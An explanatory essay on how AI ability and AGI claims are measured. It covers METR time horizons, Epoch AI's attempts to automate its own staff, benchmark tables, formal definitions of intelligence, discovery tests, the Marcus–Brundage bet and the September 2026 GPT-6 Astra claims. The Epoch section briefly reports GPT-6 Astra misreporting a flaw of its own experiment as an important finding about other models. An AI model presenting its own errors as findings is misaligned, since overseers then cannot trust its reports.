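METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures ability by the length of the tasks a system can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that took people anywhere from about a second to many hours. The team timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, and AI agents attempted each task about eight times.

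An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it has an even chance of success. To find it, the team fitted a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))),

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is 0 and the chance of success is one half.

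The horizon of the best models doubled roughly every seven months between 2019, when GPT-2's was two seconds, and 2025, when OpenAI's o3 reached about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues calculated that if the trend continued, the horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

At 80% reliability, horizons were four to six times shorter. Taking five as typical, o3's 110 minutes shrinks to 22. The formula also gives a rough idea of what happens beyond that. An 80% chance of success requires β × ln(h/t) = ln 4, so a fivefold gap means β = ln 4 / ln 5 ≈ 0.86. For 99% reliability,

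h/t = e^(ln 99 / 0.86) ≈ 210,

which would leave o3 with tasks that take a person about half a minute. This is an extrapolation, and METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks. But it shows how little a long 50% horizon guarantees. The figures for GPT-6 Astra that Huxiu reported, about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%, imply an even steeper drop of about tenfold.

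Whether a 50% success rate is good enough depends on how much harm a failure would do. It is very useful to a programmer who can quickly check the result and try again, but it would be unacceptable for running a payroll. Poleg, in *The Task Horizon*, presents a chart of METR's 50% figures as the length of software work that AI can complete "reliably", but a system that fails half the time is not reliable.

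Success rates also vary widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks it always completed could rely on it for those.

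METR explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of the task, though people often take it to be how long a system can work on its own. It says agents usually finish several times faster than people do. The people METR timed were new to each project. In one comparison, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software. A task that takes a contractor two hours might therefore take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes, and the AI's performance was in line with the contractors' times.

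Most of METR's tasks have clear instructions and are checked automatically. Agents did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those without clear feedback, but improved on them at a similar rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other activities, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen. The trends were similar but the horizons differed greatly, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. METR also says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs.

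METR is also running out of hard tasks. It enlarged its collection in January 2026 but acknowledged that even the new version had relatively few tasks hard enough for the latest models (METR, 2026). When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own staff

Epoch AI avoided the shortage of hard tasks by using tasks from its own work. In February 2026 its researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents several tasks from his job. The agents failed every task, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade. Epoch AI presented his trial as a method other people could copy by choosing tasks they do regularly and repeating the trial as models improve.

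A larger version followed in October, with 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each of six models got a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Staff graded the work against a checklist of what they would expect from a colleague. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over.

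The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of that work if a person had submitted it. The score also doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, since the models may have met the easier items on the checklist. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' answers so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported this as an important finding about those models, whereas a good researcher would first have suspected a problem with the experiment.

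*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the November round, every model again fell short of the employee standard on every task. Claude Fable 5.2 led with an average of about 82%, against 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a system that has to check its own work.

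The standard is realistic, but the sample is small and comes from one unusual employer, whose staff also do the grading. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks that AI has mastered, as new versions of ARC-AGI also do, makes AI look further behind than it is. The number of tasks Epoch has handed over to AI would measure progress better than the average score on the remaining tasks.

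The table shows how much the results depend on what counts as success.

| Test | What the score measures | Result | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Share of comparisons in which an expert prefers the AI's work or calls it a tie | 83% (GPT-5.4) | March 2026 |
| MIT study | Share of tasks done well enough to use without edits | About 65% | Late 2025 |
| Remote Labor Index | Share of freelance projects a client would accept | 2.5% | October 2025 |
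| Epoch AI | Share of the staff checklist met | About 82% (Claude Fable 5.2) | November 2026 |
| GDPx | Score on difficult work in high-value fields | 12% | November 2026 |

### Ability, employment and profit

Waiting to see whether AI replaces workers is an unreliable way to avoid these choices, because employers can take a long time to adopt a technology that already works. Factories needed about forty years to reorganise around electric motors, and a hospital or bank today has to deal with regulators, old software and staff who don't trust the new system. In a survey by Epoch AI, one worker in five reported that AI now did all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. The most common such task was analysing data, reported by 7.1% of respondents. Epoch AI notes that this doesn't necessarily mean anyone lost a job.

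Jobs can also disappear without a machine being able to do them. Ernest Davis observes that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did. An online shop needs far fewer shop assistants, even though it has no robot that greets customers, fetches a larger size and refolds the jumper. Employment figures are therefore weak evidence of what machines can or cannot do.

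Often the job survives in a different form. Suppose a translator spends eight hours a day drafting and two checking, and AI takes over the drafting. AI now does 80% of her old job, measured in hours, but she still has work and may spend all ten hours checking five times as many pages. Whether her job has been automated depends on whether one counts tasks or occupations. The same distinction separated the two dates in the AI Impacts surveys by 69 years.

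Economic criteria also differ on whether physical work counts. Nilsson's list included the roofer's helper, and the charter doesn't exclude roofing, but GDPval does. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) also excludes it, because its working definition of AGI is an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. Mollick admits that this leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. The narrower definition is reasonable for a claim about cognition, since a physical disability doesn't make a person less intelligent, but it is inadequate for a claim that AI can do most economically valuable work.

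Profit is the least direct evidence of AGI. It depends on competition, patents, prices and the cost of computing power as well as on what a system can do. If three companies released equally capable AGI systems at about the same time, a price war might leave none of them with much profit. A company with a mediocre product could be very profitable if it had no competitors.

Taken literally, the charter's definition also compares a system with a whole workforce. The US government's classification lists 867 occupations. Someone who mastered a new one every year would need more than four centuries to cover half of them, so no one would pass. "Most economically valuable work" therefore describes something closer to superintelligence than to a machine that matches a person, at least if the system must already know every job.

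Nilsson's idea of a system that people can teach allows a fairer comparison. Testers could pick occupations at random, give the system the training a new recruit would get in each, and see how often an employer would keep it on after the trial period. People could take the same trial in one occupation each, and many of them would also fail it.

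## Criteria for superintelligence and the test of original discovery

Most tests of AI compare a machine with people or rely on people to write the questions and mark the answers. Once a machine is better than everyone at the work being tested, neither method can show whether it is slightly or vastly better.

### Where human scales run out

An IQ score describes how rare a result is. Scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about one person in 76 billion would have an IQ of 200. Because 76 billion is roughly nine times the number of people alive, nobody could assemble a sample to check what such a score means. Percentiles reach their limit even sooner, once a system outperforms everyone. "Superhuman", the top of DeepMind's levels, covers every system that beats all humans, however large the margin.

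Errors in the marking also matter more near the top. If 5% of an answer key is wrong, a physicist who answers every question correctly scores 95%, while a system that has memorised the key scores 100%. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) describes a study in which physicists reviewed 250 answers that AI models had supposedly got wrong on physics tests. Only 12 were real physics errors. The tests had faulty questions, ambiguous definitions and incorrect reference answers, and after the researchers fixed them, scores that had been as low as 30% rose to as high as 94%.

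People can still test a system that exceeds human ability where an answer is much easier to check than to find. A chess engine can play other engines, and anyone with a calculator can confirm that two numbers multiply to give a third, even if finding them took years. No such check exists for a plan to reform a country's pensions.

### Bostrom's definition

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program doesn't qualify, however well it plays. He distinguishes three forms.

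A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it would do a year of human thinking in about 53 minutes. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, in the way that people are smarter than other animals such as chimpanzees, which could not work out calculus in any number or any amount of time.

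Speed is the easiest of the three to test, since an examiner can give the system ordinary work and time it. The collective form makes it harder to say what the examiner is testing, because a thousand copies of one agent could count as one system or a thousand. Quality is the hardest to test, because the examiner may not understand the answers. Bostrom expected that any one form could eventually produce the others. A very fast mind, for example, could spend its extra time designing a smarter one.

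The definition has no number in it. "Greatly", "virtually all" and "of interest" leave open much the same choices as definitions of AGI do.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to remove people from the definition altogether. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned this into a formula:

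Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

π is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment μ sends it observations and rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Without these shrinking weights, the sum could be infinite, because there are infinitely many environments.

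Suppose there were only two environments, each with two buttons. In the first, the same button always gives a reward, and the shortest program for it is 3 bits long. In the second, the rewarded button follows a long fixed sequence, and the shortest program for it is 5 bits long. (Real programs would be longer.) The weights are 2^(−3) = 0.125 and 2^(−5) ≈ 0.031. One agent, a specialist, has the sequence built in and follows it in both environments. The other, a learner, starts with no knowledge of either environment.

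| Agent | Reward, first environment | Reward, second environment | Υ | Υ with the program lengths swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.094 | 0.141 |
| Learner | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.131 | 0.103 |

Both agents have a plain average of 0.75, but the learner has the higher Υ because it does better in the simpler environment.

The last column shows why the result depends on the reference machine, the imaginary computer that runs the programs. A machine with a built-in command for the long sequence might need 3 bits to simulate the second environment and 5 for the first, and the specialist would then score higher. For any two reference machines, the program lengths differ by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be large. A difference of 100 bits changes a weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. In 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike proved that an agent that is ideal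 under one reference machine can score close to the minimum under another.

Nobody can compute Υ exactly either, because that requires knowing the length of the shortest program for each environment. To check whether a 40-bit program is the shortest, there are about a trillion shorter programs to try, and some may run forever without producing anything. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all the programs that never stop.

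The measure provides a scale that continues past human level, but it gives most of the weight to simple environments. A program that simulated an office, including its people and their politics, would be so long that its weight would be practically zero.

José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe tried to make the idea usable. They replaced K with a computable measure of complexity that takes running time into account. In their "anytime" test, published in 2010, a computer generates small interactive worlds and adjusts their difficulty to the agent's performance. The examiner can stop at any time and get an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. According to the AGI Society, the test is meant to suit agents with very different levels and speeds of intelligence. In 2011, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and three colleagues gave a simplified version to 20 people and to Q-learning, a basic learning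 algorithm. The algorithm did about as well as the people, so that version was badly calibrated.

### Rediscovering general relativity

The discovery criterion needs no scale, because the examiner only has to recognise one extraordinary result. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

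The system could draw on substantial earlier work. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. General relativity gives that figure without any adjustable number, so examiners could check a proposed theory against it.

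The early cutoff is meant to prevent contamination. Data scientists often test a forecasting model on events from after the period its training data covers, and Hawkins (2025), in *Improving AGI Evaluation*, recommends doing the same with research. His example is to train a system only on material from before the Bitcoin white paper and see whether it can produce something equivalent.

Disguising the problem before giving it to a modern model isn't enough. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment in which a fairly small language model had to choose which of two theories reinterpreted the evidence. It was right 87% of the time when it saw the quantities' real names, but only 48% when the researchers had changed them, and guessing would give 50%. The exception was relativity, which the model got right every time because the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) identifies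 the theory whatever the symbols are called.

Training on old text reduces leakage of later knowledge but doesn't eliminate it. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, April 2026) presented a model trained on English text from before 1931 that still contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Old books can have modern introductions or footnotes, some documents are misdated, and modern software for reading scanned pages can insert modern facts. Teaching the model to hold a conversation also risked leakage, because Levine and colleagues used Claude to rate its answers.

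Models limited to old text have too little to learn from. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) collected 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from 1700 to 1913, while leading models train on tens of trillions. Only 0.13% of the collection came from Royal Society papers, and much of the physics Einstein relied on was in German. Their model scored 43% on a set of easy school science questions, where guessing gives about 25% and a smaller modern model scored 77%. Such a weak model's failure to find general relativity would hardly be evidence about what AI can do.

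A single success could be luck. If a model has a 1% chance of stumbling on the right idea in any one attempt, it has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of doing so at least once in 300 attempts. Examiners who already know the theory would recognise the right idea, but a physicist in 1911 would have had to pick it out from hundreds of wrong ones. The system should therefore have to commit to one answer, and it should be tested on several different discoveries.

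The best-known attempt is Machina Mirabilis, a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, reports that Hla gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and a thought experiment about a lift that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to light quanta. It mostly failed, producing plausible period language without connecting the observations. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, one version was trained further to explain why such observations contradict nineteenth-century physics. This training makes even a success less impressive, because Hla already knew which observations mattered.

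Hawkins distinguishes between levels of agency. Solving a stated problem takes less agency than being given a whole field and finding a problem worth solving. An examiner who asks a system for a theory of gravity that explains Mercury's orbit has already chosen the problem, which Einstein did for himself.

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) predicts that language models will fail the test whatever their training data. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that they can find patterns in data and deduce consequences from assumptions, but cannot come up with new assumptions when data are scarce. An experiment by the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gives this argument some support. They trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity, and it reportedly produced a different wrong law for each system. This is a real failure in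 one specialised model, but it can't establish a limit on all language models.

Simulated worlds also avoid most of the practical problems of the 1911 test. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests giving AI artificial worlds with hidden laws and testing whether it can find simple theories of them. No old book contains the answer, and examiners can create thousands of worlds, so one lucky guess would count for little. If AI succeeded there but still found no new physics, that might be because the remaining laws of nature are too complex or too hard to test.

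The 1911 test is much too strict as a criterion for AGI, since almost no human could pass it. A pass would be strong evidence of scientific creativity but not of generality.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI would manage eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks cover more than science, and a panel of judges decides the outcome. Brundage bet that AI would succeed. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to one of Brundage's choice. At these 10-to-1 odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average.

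The judges have not announced any rulings, so the last column of the table is a rough assessment of the public evidence.

| Task | Could a typical adult do it? | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes, and summarise it accurately | Yes | Unclear |
| 2. Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | Yes | Probably |
| 3. Write engaging short biographies without inventing facts | Many could | Unclear |
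| 4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Many could | Probably, for simple games |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | No | Unclear |
| 6. Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | No | Unclear |
| 7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize | No | No public example |
| 8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar | No | No public example |
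| 9. Make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize | No | Disputed |
| 10. Convert any written mathematical proof into a form a computer can check | No | Very nearly |

Tasks 7, 8 and 9 must be done with little or no human involvement. One reader of the bet objected that they require something close to superintelligence and that hardly anyone could do even one. Brundage needs at least one of them to reach eight, because there are only seven other tasks. A typical adult would manage about four of the ten, so the list is badly calibrated as a criterion for AGI, although the AGI Society reports that Marcus and Brundage proposed eight successes as strong evidence of generality.

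Task 10 is the closest to completion. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, that dozens of AI agents had produced a computer-checked version of the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which is about 15,000 pages long. For task 4, GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are encouraging, but commercial games are larger and faster. The "reliably" and "bug-free" requirements make task 6 difficult, because even the best models' success rates fall as software tasks get longer.

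Readers found other weaknesses in the terms. One pointed out that they do not require repeated success, so a single good legal brief might count. Another noted that 10,000 lines in one programming language can contain hundreds of times as much logic as the same number in another. The terms also refer to AI "systems" in the plural, so eight specialised programs might win the bet for Brundage even if none of them was general.

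### The proofs of autumn 2026

In 2023 Bubeck wondered what it would mean if a model proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a proof found with Claude. Linford (2026) reports in *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker* that the draft in ordinary prose ran past 250,000 pages. Alpöge also released a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

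That version is 17 million lines long. Reading it at a line a second for 40 hours a week would take more than two years. *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude* (Linford, 2026) reports that volunteer mathematicians still certified the proof within a day, because dozens of people could run the checker on their own machines. People only have to make sure that the theorem stated in Lean is really the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof adds no extra assumptions. Formal proof checking is a rare test that works above human level, since the checker needs none of the author's ability.

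On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. According to *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November but said that it did not properly credit the earlier human work it rests on. The result is half of a Millennium Prize problem, and the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

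These extraordinary results show that AI at its best, at least when working with an expert, can now do more than people had managed on these problems. Critics had dismissed earlier AI proofs partly because the problems were obscure, but the Riemann hypothesis is famous. The results don't refute Zahavy's claim, because a proof deduces what follows from accepted axioms, and Zahavy concedes that models can do that. But the line between deduction and invention is less sharp than that suggests. Mullainathan called AI's May 2026 disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős a real conceptual advance, because the AI had introduced small new abstractions.

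A Lean check establishes that a proof is correct, but not how much of it came from the AI. Alpöge is an expert, and readers can't tell from the finished proof who had which idea. Another of OpenAI's projects is better evidence of what a model can do alone. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt each, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). It then posted solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. Because the number of attempts is known, readers can estimate a success rate, which they can't do from a single famous proof.

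None of this establishes generality. Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI because a developer can check answers automatically and train a model on its successes. A teacher trying to work out why a pupil has stopped talking in class has no automatic way to check the answer. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, the historian Breen (2026) similarly expects models to do best in his field on problems whose solutions can be clearly proved or disproved.

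The achievements also came from different systems. In September OpenAI disclosed a proof for another Millennium Prize problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The AGI Society points out that an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra produced the proof, and that Astra only formalised and verified it. A list of the year's best results therefore shows what the field can do, and may overstate the range of any one model.

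The models that produced such results have far broader abilities than Deep Blue, but the evidence for that breadth comes from other tests, which have given mixed results. In the same month as the Riemann proof, for example, no model met Epoch AI's employee standard on any task. A system that far exceeds people in mathematics but falls short of them in ordinary office research does not meet Bostrom's definition.

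Some people reply that AI this good at mathematics will soon help design better AI, and that its remaining weaknesses will then disappear. They may be right, but that is a forecast about later systems, and a proof in number theory is weak evidence of how soon it will come true.

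## September 2026: GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI has arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. By the evening of 6 September, OpenAI's president and the chief executive of Nvidia, its main chip supplier, had both said that AGI was here. Their statements prompted the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, to assess Astra against the tests researchers have proposed since 1950.

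### What the executives said

At a press briefing on launch day, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had contractual consequences, because the clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft had lapsed, and that it was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, interpreted this as an admission that AGI had become a marketing term.

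Brockman also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society attributes the remark to an interview published the next day, but a StudioMeyer blog post places it in the briefing. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported the same opinion on launch day and added that Brockman left users to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI.

In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) reads the talk of an "era" as a historical claim, not a measurement. The first smartphone lacked many features of today's phones, yet people now date the smartphone era from it. Nobody can check such a claim for years. But Brockman's "We're there" is about the present, so it is fair to ask what he meant.

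Brockman came closest to an answer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. The interviewer asked whether AGI would need to keep learning after training. Brockman said the important thing is that a system can learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs, and that it doesn't matter whether it does this by changing the model or by writing notes on a scratchpad. Hendrycks and colleagues do not count such notes as memory. Brockman did not say how well a system must learn, or compared with whom. He expected most people's threshold for AGI to fall somewhere among the previous model, Astra and the next one. That is a wide range, since Astra scored about eight times as high as its predecessor on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3.

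Jensen Huang of Nvidia was blunter, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he was replying to a claim by the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre campus in Abilene, Texas, that the town was "the birthplace of AGI". Huang's post mentioned the 100,000 or more Nvidia chips behind Astra and the 400,000 due next. Nvidia had also invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February.

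Huang's financial interest doesn't make his claim false, but he had also declared AGI in March, and if he was right then, AGI did not arrive with Astra. Kahn (2026) reported the March declaration in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* According to TechSpot, Huang cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw.

In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, judged AGI to be very close and GPT-5.6 to be near the threshold, according to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. By early September he was calling AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", as Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports. The two opinions are compatible, since a system can be close to a vague threshold. But OpenAI ended a product briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", which it had little reason to do if it considered the term irrelevant.

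The AGI Society points out that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The Next Web believes Brockman was using OpenAI's description of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", but that description doesn't set a threshold either. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked Information Age which humans the phrase refers to, what the systems are smarter at, and with what tools and memory.

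### Which tests Astra had taken

The AGI Society published its comparison on 10 September, a week after the launch. The best direct evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize ran that test itself, while OpenAI had reported most of the other results. The table combines the society's figures with others from Franzen (2026), *'Welcome to the AGI era'*.

| Benchmark | Subject | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
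| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% |
| BenchCAD | Computer-aided design | 95.9% |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 74.1% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (offline subset) | Using ordinary software through the screen | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional tasks for AI agents | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work at a computer's command line | 57.9% |
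| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert-level academic questions | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Automating business workflows | 41.4% |

For two of the oldest proposals, the society had to rely on results from earlier GPT models. One was Turing's imitation game. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 had done well in Jones and Bergen's version, and a newer model usually keeps its predecessors' skills. But those results depended heavily on the prompt, and a developer may train a new model to be less likely to pose as a person, so Astra could score higher or lower than its predecessors.

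The other was the Lovelace test, which Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues proposed in 2001. To pass, a machine must produce something its designers cannot explain from its design. This was hard for hand-written programs, because their programmers could trace every step. The test is much too easy for a neural network if read literally, because its developers can't fully explain even its ordinary answers.

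The society added that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed criteria. Astra works with a screen, keyboard and mouse, so someone would have to connect it to a robot before it could try to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen or take Goertzel's robot student test. Nilsson's employment test would involve months of ordinary jobs, and the model was a week old. The society also included the Marcus–Brundage bet, which has no rulings yet.

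### What the uneven scores mean

Each percentage in the table depends on how hard the designers made the questions as well as on Astra's ability, so the scores alone don't establish that Astra is brilliant at mathematics and mediocre at office work. A typical adult would score close to zero on FrontierMath but could do many of the tasks in OSWorld, such as filling in a form. Without a human baseline for each test, readers can't tell from the table where Astra is ahead of people. Its 41.4% on AutomationBench might be better or worse than an office worker would manage.

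The lower scores are still informative about Astra on its own. A model that completes about four in ten workflows needs someone to check all of them, which is hard to reconcile with the phrase "highly autonomous" in OpenAI's charter.

A score also leaves out time. On OSWorld 2.0, Astra took roughly 40 minutes a task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, took 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. If the scores are read as success rates, the number of successful tasks per hour is

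Astra: 0.726 × 60/40 ≈ 1.09

Sol: 0.657 × 60/75 ≈ 0.53.

Astra therefore gets about twice as much done in an hour, although its score is only seven points higher. The higher output would matter to a business, but it makes little difference to whether Astra can do the remaining 27%.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* notes that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of paid work. The news site EconoTimes reported on 28 October that OpenAI had still given no result. GPT-5.4 had already reached 83% in March, so OpenAI may have thought the test was nearly saturated, and the missing result doesn't mean that Astra did badly. But GDPval is the benchmark closest to the charter's definition of AGI, so a good score on it would have been more relevant to Brockman's claim than a good score in mathematics.

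### Why the abilities of different models do not add up

OpenAI disclosed its Navier–Stokes proof within days of the executives' statements. The AGI Society warns against counting the proof in Astra's favour, because a stronger internal model produced it.

Generality is a claim about a single system's range, so adding up several systems' best results assumes, without showing it, that one system could achieve them all. A hospital may employ a surgeon, a pharmacist and an accountant without having one employee who can do all three jobs. The mistake is easy to make with AI because a company's models often share a name and are built in similar ways.

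An exception to the rule would be an OpenAI product that passed each request to whichever of the company's models was best at it. That product would be one system and could be credited with all the models' abilities, though it would still have to choose well between them and handle jobs that needed several at once. On 3 September OpenAI was offering Astra, not such a combination.

The table has a similar problem, because it lists results from different setups under one name. Astra had access to tools for Humanity's Last Exam, and its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 required OpenAI's own adapter. A customer may have to reproduce several setups to get all the published results.

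### The objections

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published on launch day, Gary Marcus (2026) called the model impressive. He had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he felt vindicated when ARC Prize found Astra writing them down as it played. He thought the main question was how robust this ability is, and he expected problems with open-ended real-world tasks, since recent models do best where answers can be checked. He also complained that enthusiasts had been given early access and sceptics had not, which would make the first reviews more favourable than those from a fair sample.

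The benchmark scores support his point about checkable answers only loosely. Command-line tasks usually have checkable answers too, but Astra scored 40 points lower on them than on mathematics. A better example is a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran on its own. Huxiu reports that the AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in the shop's first four months. The shop opened well before Astra's release, so its failure may be weak evidence of what the newer model can do.

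Marcus was harsher about Huang, who he said had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, but he answered Huang with the ten tasks from his bet with Brundage, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. The accusation is partly unfair, because the bet dates from the end of 2024, almost a year before the definition and long before Astra. But Forrester is right that the tasks are a poor standard for AGI, and Marcus would have done better to score Astra on the definition he had signed.

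Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. He said he would eat his hat if people didn't find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" and Astra cannot. People can test this prediction, much as Shane Legg proposed. One such failure would show that Astra doesn't match people at everything, but it could still meet the weaker standard of matching them across a wide range of tasks.

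Johnson objects that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra against, and that a high score on a benchmark can show only strong performance on that benchmark. She calls the dispute "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". Her objection is a good reason to say that Brockman and Huang had not shown that AGI exists, but without a stable definition nobody can show that it doesn't exist either.

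Ben Goertzel had used Astra, and told Musser that it did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it was faster. He also thought it lacked a creative spark. The first remark doesn't rule out AGI, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can, and nothing more, would be AGI by most definitions. It would count against Astra only if there were much of his work that Astra couldn't do. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objected that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. That objection applies only if AGI has to learn efficiently, as Chollet's definition requires.

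### Those who agreed

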